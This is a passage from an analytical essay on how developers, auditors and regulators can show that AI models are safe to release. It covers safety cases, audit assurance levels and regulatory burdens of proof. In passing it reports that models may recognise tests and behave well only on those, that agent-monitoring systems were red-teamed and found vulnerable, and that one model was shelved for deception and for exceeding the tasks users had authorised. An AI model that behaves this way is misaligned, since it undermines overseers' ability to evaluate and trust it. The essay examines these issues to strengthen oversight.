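Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet never killed anyone, the miles needed to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe would be

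ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed to test a claim about deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing a claim about injuries takes far fewer miles.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
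| A rate no worse than human drivers', if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is in fact 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the first figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, most of them while carrying paying customers or going to pick them up.

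Waymo's evidence on injuries is strong. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a separate study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Counting all the kinds of crashes it included, that study found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

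The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a "serious injury or worse", or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. A single death would raise the limit to 1.75. A system that avoids nearly all serious crashes probably also prevents deaths, but this is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

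The comparison with RAND's figure is also imperfect because the national death rate covers every kind of road and vehicle, whereas Waymo's human benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas it serves. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to Waymo's reliance on urban roads it has already mapped. Waymo accumulated the miles over years of software updates, so they are less direct evidence about the next version.

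Before Waymo releases a new configuration, it uses a safety case to argue that its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash figures afterwards to check whether the process worked, not to support that claim. AI developers could do the same, but the later check would work only for harms common enough to count, because there would be no data on a rare catastrophe until one happened.

### The parts of a safety case

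A safety case combines evidence that no single test could supply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides one into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is what must be true for the system to be safe enough. The argument explains how the evidence shows that the objective is met, and the scope is the set of conditions, including assumptions, under which the argument applies. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they accept the argument, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

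A short case for the developer with 520 clean answers might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | This version of the product, with its safeguards on, answers fewer than 1% of requests for chemical weapons instructions harmfully |
| Argument | If the rate were 1% or higher, 520 random prompts would all get harmless answers less than 1% of the time |
| Evidence | The 520 transcripts, a record of how testers chose the prompts, an expert check of the grader, and the test's results on a positive control |
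| Assumptions | The prompts are independent and resemble real requests, the grader catches harmful answers, the model does not recognise the test, and customers get the version tested |

Writing the assumptions down lets a reviewer calculate how wrong they can be before the case fails. A 1% limit needs 299 clean answers at 95% confidence, so the developer's 520 clean answers can lose up to 42% of their value as evidence and still meet it. Suppose the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, and the model recognises 20% of the prompts as tests and behaves well on those. The result is then equivalent to about 333 clean answers, and the upper limit is 0.9%, which still meets the objective. If overlap between the prompts reduces their value by another third, the upper limit rises to about 1.3% and the case fails, although none of the three problems would have caused that alone.

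Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must ultimately show that the system is safe enough, and a system that meets the objective of a 1% harm rate may not be. Even at the 0.574% limit from the original calculation, an attacker who sends 400 independent requests has a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer. The developer would need a second argument, for example that its monitoring suspends accounts after a few such requests, or that the model's harmful answers are too inaccurate to use. Either argument would need evidence that the 520 prompts do not provide.

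### From the 2024 proposals to reusable templates

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, made one of the first detailed proposals for advanced AI. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
- control: it could not do so with the existing restrictions and monitoring in place
- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended
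- deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

They expected developers to move down the list as models became more capable. Meta's conclusion about Muse Spark relied on the product's safeguards, so it is mainly an argument about control. The 520 clean answers are evidence of trustworthiness rather than inability.

An inability argument takes much more work. Under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a red team lists ways that users or the model could cause a catastrophe, then designs simpler tasks that anyone attempting them would have to be able to do. The model must fail these tasks even after training on them. The developer also has to show that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers. The last is hardest to show, because outsiders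 may later find better software tools to combine with the model.

Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates to standardise safety cases and applies them to a system that evaluates government tenders. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on fixed specifications and predictable behaviour, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that model changes. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the safety case with results from testing and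 use.

When nobody can say what the correct output is, Lee and colleagues allow a developer to argue that its system is no worse than the person or program it replaces. This is often the only practical comparison, but it proves little if that person or program was unsafe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many of the older systems were never formally certified.

### How confident to be in the case

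A safety case can set a strict limit and still leave doubt about whether the system meets it. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. No test could show directly that a system meets this limit, because that would take 30 million years without such an event. The risk estimate therefore has to rest on the safety case's argument, which may be wrong.

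Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that the argument is sound and that the yearly risk is 1 in 10 million. If it is unsound, the reviewer thinks the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000011,

or eleven times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To get the overall risk down to the limit, the reviewer would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the argument. Making the model safer on paper would hardly help.

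Littlewood and Strigini want engineers to state both the failure rate they claim and their confidence in that claim, as numbers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers may attach a probability to each step of the argument and combine these into an estimate of overall risk. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose such figures altogether, because they think the figures can't be obtained for design faults and that using them invites self-deception. Even if the figures for an AI model are mostly guesses, a release board can use them to find the step that contributes most doubt, while giving little weight to the total.

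### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case less than two years earlier. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case's writers had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft and had left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved. Nearly everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

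An AI safety case could easily fail as the Nimrod case did. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to release the model, often to a deadline, and most earlier models have caused no catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the wider criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They reply that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. Practitioners' opinions are weak evidence, because practitioners also worked on the Nimrod case.

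Haddon-Cave's own response is more persuasive. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger rather than try to confirm that all was well. Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" for a separate document, which argues that the system is dangerous. They propose that reviewers read it alongside the developer's safety case, much as a court hears both sides. For the 520 prompts, someone would have to look for the prompt that works. This would cost more, and the opposing team would need access to the model, but it directly addresses the assumption that misled the Nimrod's reviewers.

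### Where developers set their own bar

A plant owner has to justify the required integrity level to outsiders, who can compare it with a published standard. AI developers mostly write their own release standards and judge whether their models meet them.

These standards can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

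OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results, without proof that the model would cause harm. Poor results should be enough when the developer has to show that a system is safe. The company also gave something up by holding the model back, so the decision is better evidence that it applies a standard than a policy document would be. But the decision shows only that this model fell short of the standard. To judge whether the standard is high enough, an outsider would need to know the pass mark and the results of models that met it.

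Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI greatly accelerating AI progress, which is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, five days after the evaluator METR published its own assessment of the company's pace. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said that it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

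Acting on a forecast makes sense when precautions take months to build and the danger could arrive sooner. Buhl and colleagues' safety margin similarly includes a year of expected improvement. But a company with a commercial reason to delay the precautions could forecast slower progress, and outsiders would find that forecast hard to disprove. A developer could make this harder to do by publishing in advance which measurements the forecast uses and what values would trigger the threshold, as engineers do when they set a failure rate before they build.

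## What auditors can attest and how confidently

If a developer publishes its measurements and thresholds in advance, an auditor can check whether it kept to them and sign a statement saying so. The signature's value depends on how much work the auditor did and what the statement claims. Accountants have standard wordings for different amounts of work, and a group of researchers proposed similar grades for audits of AI companies in January 2026.

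### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on information other than past financial accounts, such as a sustainability report. Auditors can offer two levels of assurance under the standard.

For reasonable assurance, auditors must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though not to zero. They learn how the company produces its information, test any internal checks they plan to rely on, and gather their own evidence. If they find no serious problem, they give a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the statement is fairly stated, in all material respects".

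For limited assurance, auditors accept a higher risk of reaching a wrong conclusion and do less work. They mostly question staff and look for figures that don't fit together. They report only that "nothing has come to our attention" to make them believe that the statement is materially wrong. They must follow up any sign of trouble they find, but they may leave much unexamined. As with a clean test result, this wording is good evidence only if the auditors' work would probably have exposed a problem. The standard therefore requires them to summarise what they did.

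Auditors also need suitable criteria, meaning clear and neutral standards for judging the statement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doubts that such criteria exist for the largest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. The objection applies strongly to a claim like "the risk is very low", but much less to a claim about how a model answered 520 prompts.

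### Enough evidence of the right kind

Auditors need evidence that is both sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. A large amount of irrelevant or unreliable evidence is still inadequate.

Anthropic's risk report from February 2026 had both problems. The company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the sample too small, which is a problem of quantity. It also criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer choices, and noted that people answer such surveys inaccurately, which are problems of quality. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record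 since release supported it, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. An auditor who was asked whether the report supported its conclusion would have had to say no, even though the conclusion was probably right.

A mistake or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the statement. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit before tax. Safety claims have no such convention, and even a small error can be material. Few readers would care if a reported refusal rate of 94.0% should have been 93.8%. One harmful answer among the developer's 520 is also a difference of 0.2 percentage points, but it would be material because the developer said there were none.

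### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work with a formula for the risk that they will approve a statement that is materially wrong:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the statement would be wrong if nobody checked it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks would miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would also miss it.

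Suppose a developer claims that its model answers fewer than 1% of requests in some category harmfully. The auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, and wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. Detection risk can then be at most

0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 25%.

A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 25% chance of passing 138 new, randomly chosen prompts. An auditor who sets a risk at 100% gives the developer no credit for it.

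| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Clean answers needed for a 1% limit | Clean answers needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 138 | 1,386 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 230 | 2,302 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 299 | 2,995 |

Trusting the developer's checks lets the auditor run 92 fewer prompts in the first case and 916 fewer in the second, so an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to trust them. The formula also slightly understates the risk to a reader who sees a clean opinion. In the first row, 5% of all such claims would be wrong but still pass. If correct claims always pass, the wrong ones make up 5.9% of the claims the auditor approves.

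For AI, all three inputs are hard to estimate. Accountants can use thousands of earlier audits to estimate how often companies misstate their inventory. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and nobody has counted how often their safety claims turn out to be wrong.

Control risk is uncertain because few outsiders have tested developers' internal checks. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and later that year another did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which shows that the controls can fail but not how often.

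Detection risk depends on whether the auditor's tests could expose the problem, which is doubtful if the model can tell when it is being tested. The auditor may also miss the same errors as the developer. If both use the same grading model, for example, both will miss the harmful answers it fails to flag. Suppose the auditor's tests miss 25% of errors overall, and the developer's own checks miss all of those as well. With the first row's inputs, audit risk is then 12.5% instead of 5%.

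### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far to trust an audit of a leading AI company. Its 40-odd authors include METR's president and staff of other organisations that evaluate AI, some of which would gain work from the proposal.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see and do | What they can detect | What they can miss | Ready when? |
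|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; read selected documents; interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Get partial access to the model's internals, training logs and decision records; rerun some internal tests; check that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
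| AAL-3, high | Several years | Get full access to all models; examine anything they choose; monitor continuously; review major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Add tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

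The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed large investments soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

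Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued in its report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that auditors "found no evidence" of an ability, which is close to the accountants' wording for limited assurance.

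The levels are defined by the auditors' time, access and methods, and have no measured error rate. To help measure one, a developer could plant a few faults as positive controls, such as an altered test log or a disabled filter, and record how many an audit team found. AAL-2 plausibly gives more confidence than AAL-1, but nobody can say how much more until someone does this.

### True findings that mislead

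An auditor can be right about one model and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The first is to audit only the most visible product. A developer may also have research models, previews for business partners, versions trained for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. If the 520 prompts went to the public chatbot, the result is not evidence of how a customer's version with weaker filters behaves.

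The audited system can also change. A developer can keep the same model but give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests elsewhere, and an old finding may no longer apply. AAL-2 auditors therefore check that the system they tested matches the one in use.

Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single conversation, yet help someone who splits the request across several conversations. An auditor can also wrongly judge a system unsafe because its model has dangerous abilities, since good safeguards can keep the risk low.

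Finally, a company with good filters on its public service may still protect the model poorly against theft. Someone who steals the model can run it without the filters, which makes the auditor's favourable finding about them irrelevant.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This would reduce abstraction errors but make the audit much larger. A narrow audit can still be useful if the auditor states which version, settings and dates it covers and what it leaves out.

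### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw training data and metrics that outsiders rarely see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models. The study's length and its use of interviews resemble AAL-2, but METR addressed only one question and did not rerun Anthropic's tests.

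Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

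For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its findings. METR says it could share its overall conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

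Investors don't see financial auditors' working papers either, but they can rely on the auditors' licences, published auditing standards and regulators who inspect the audits. AI evaluators have no equivalent system yet, so redactions leave their readers with less to rely on. Readers can assess the benchmark analysis, which makes some acceleration likely but leaves its size very uncertain. They mostly have to trust METR for the conclusion that the rate has about doubled and that AI is the main cause.

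METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

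Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate as a best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt, and an auditor would probably have called that omission material. Anyone judging whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration would have wanted to know how close it was and how unsure the company felt. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found that the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

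### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but used free tokens the company supplied. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Friendships and dependence on access can compromise an evaluator too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Gyges's conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check goes too far, since METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate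 and questioned its wording. But Anthropic tolerated those criticisms, so they don't show what METR would do if a finding were likely to end its access.

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors. This puts the cost on the business that benefits from the auditor's approval and requires no public money, but it also gives auditors a reason to please the client, who decides whether to hire them again. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited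 cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone matters.

Brundage and colleagues would let AI companies pay for their audits below AAL-3, with safeguards such as waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 up, someone else would have to pay. The Gujarat results suggest making that change at a lower level. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use the money to assign auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

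Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. They suit models less well, since a developer can release several in a year, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in 2026. Brundage and colleagues would add automated monitoring, as well as reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and would have audit findings expire when their main assumptions no longer hold. Without similar measures, a developer in 2028 could truthfully cite a favourable audit of a model it had already replaced.

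### An opinion on the 520 prompts

The developer with 520 clean answers could ask an auditor to attest to four different statements.

| Statement | Strongest favourable opinion | Work it would take |
|---|---|---|
| This version gave no harmful answers to these 520 prompts | Reasonable assurance | Confirm the version and safeguards from the logs; have experts read all 520 answers |
| Fewer than 1% of requests in this category get a harmful answer | Reasonable assurance, but only after new tests | Define the category; draw at least 299 new prompts at random; try the test on a positive control; check whether the model recognises it |
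| The model does not give harmful instructions in this category | None | No practical amount of testing covers every prompt |
| The model is safe enough to release | None without agreed criteria | Someone must first decide how much harm is acceptable |

Rerunning the prompts helps to check the first statement, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor also needs the original transcripts and proof that none were left out. To check the second, the auditor needs new prompts, because the developer chose the original 520 and may have trained the model on similar ones. The figure of 299 does not count the developer's own checks as evidence, and it assumes that the auditor's test catches every harmful answer.

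Under ISAE 3000, even limited assurance must be meaningful, and 520 prompts are too few to give meaningful assurance about a rare harm. An auditor who had spent one afternoon on the third statement should therefore decline, even though they could truthfully write that "nothing has come to our attention" to contradict it. If the auditor found a single harmful answer, they should give an adverse opinion. Moving up to AAL-4 would make it much harder for the developer to hide a known failure, but the auditor still could not vouch for untested prompts.

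## What regulators require before and after release

An auditor who lacks agreed criteria can decline to say whether a model is safe enough, but a regulator can't do so as easily, because doing nothing also determines whether the product can be sold. If the maker has the burden of proof, the product stays off the market until the maker proves its case. If the agency has the burden, the product stays on sale until the agency proves that it shouldn't be.

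### Drugs

Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after its maker applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress then barred new drugs from sale until the FDA approved them.

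The maker must now present "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled trials from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The phrase means something different when a court reviews an agency's decision.

For decades the FDA usually wanted two such trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, made one trial the normal requirement. The confirmatory evidence can come from animal studies, related drugs, patient records or research on how the drug works. According to Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), former officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the change. In June 2026 the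 FDA centred its revised draft guidance on the one-trial approach, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The FDA will also consider how serious and common the disease is, and whether a second trial would be ethical and feasible.

Requiring one trial instead of two gives up a lot of evidence. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would do that well no more than 2.5% of the time, so a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. If an effective drug passes each trial 90% of the time, it is 36 times as likely as a useless drug to pass one trial (a likelihood ratio of 36) and 1,296 times as likely to pass two. To replace the second trial, the confirmatory evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 36 too, and usually nobody can say whether an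 animal study is that strong.

BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that the FDA may still ask for two trials if nobody is sure how a drug works, if the trial measured a short-term or surrogate outcome, or if the trial was flawed. Most AI safety evaluations would meet at least the first two conditions. Nobody can fully explain why a model refuses a request, and refusing test prompts is a surrogate for not helping real attackers.

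All this concerns whether a drug works. On safety, the maker must test the drug "by all methods reasonably applicable", and the FDA weighs the known harms against the benefits, so it can approve chemotherapy drugs even though they are toxic. The maker has the burden of proof, but it doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmless.

### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to run a nuclear plant must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "reasonable assurance" of "adequate protection" for the public. Neither phrase has a numerical definition. In a 2009 dispute over renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the NRC refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95% confidence or any other percentage. It relied instead on technical judgement and compliance with its detailed rules.

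The NRC does use numerical goals. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024), a proposal for regulating AI, cites two: the risk of death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face, and a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. The first is a policy goal rather than a condition of any licence.

In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when requiring more than adequate protection. Adequate protection is therefore a fixed minimum, unlike a threshold calculated from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

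The burden of proof also shifts to the regulator once a plant has its licence. Under its long-standing backfit rule, the NRC has had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would increase safety substantially and by enough to justify its cost, unless the requirement was needed for adequate protection. This lets owners plan investments that last for decades. Such a rule would suit AI models less well, because developers replace them within months and learn about many of their abilities only after release.

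### Workplace chemicals and leaded petrol

The government has to act first to restrict a chemical in American workplaces. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage. But most of its evidence of leukaemia came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million.

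The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. According to the lead opinion, OSHA had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk before lowering the limit, though it could make cautious assumptions and didn't need scientific certainty. The opinion said that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

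Justice Marshall objected in dissent that this put the "burden of medical uncertainty" on the workers. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk that justified it, after workers had waited nine years.

A federal appeals court had been more willing to accept uncertainty in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, under a law covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. People also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so the EPA could not show how much harm came from petrol alone. The court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority wrote that judges will not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when a law is meant to prevent harm and the science is unsettled. The majority also accepted that a small chance of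 great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of lesser harm.

The EPA turned out to be right. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol.

The agency had the burden in both cases, but it needed different amounts of evidence, partly because the two laws were worded differently. OSHA could at least commission studies of factory workers, but an AI regulator with the same burden would have to show that a model was dangerous while the developer held the model, the test logs and most of the expertise.

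### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Unless the developer successfully rebuts this presumption, it must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

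The Act does not state how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, requires each developer that signs its safety chapter to define its own measurable levels of risk in advance and state which ones it accepts. Before release, the developer must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later changes. If the risks are not acceptable, it must reduce them before release or hold the model back.

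The developer then sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report justifying its decision. The report must include evaluation results and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The evaluators must try as hard as likely attackers would to draw out dangerous abilities. Independent evaluators must usually test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

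Of the AI laws now in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring proof of safety, but it has two large gaps: developers choose their own limits, and nobody at the AI Office has to approve a developer's report before a model is released. The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers in August 2026 and can now fine developers, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Developers that refuse to sign the Act's code of practice, as Meta did, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

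The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling these systems, their makers will have to check them against a list of requirements and declare that they comply, much as makers of machinery do. These rules have not yet taken effect.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Since January 2026, developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outsiders took part in those assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

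The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, but it doesn't ban releasing a model that carries such a risk. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer can still break the law with a sincere but unreasonable claim. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

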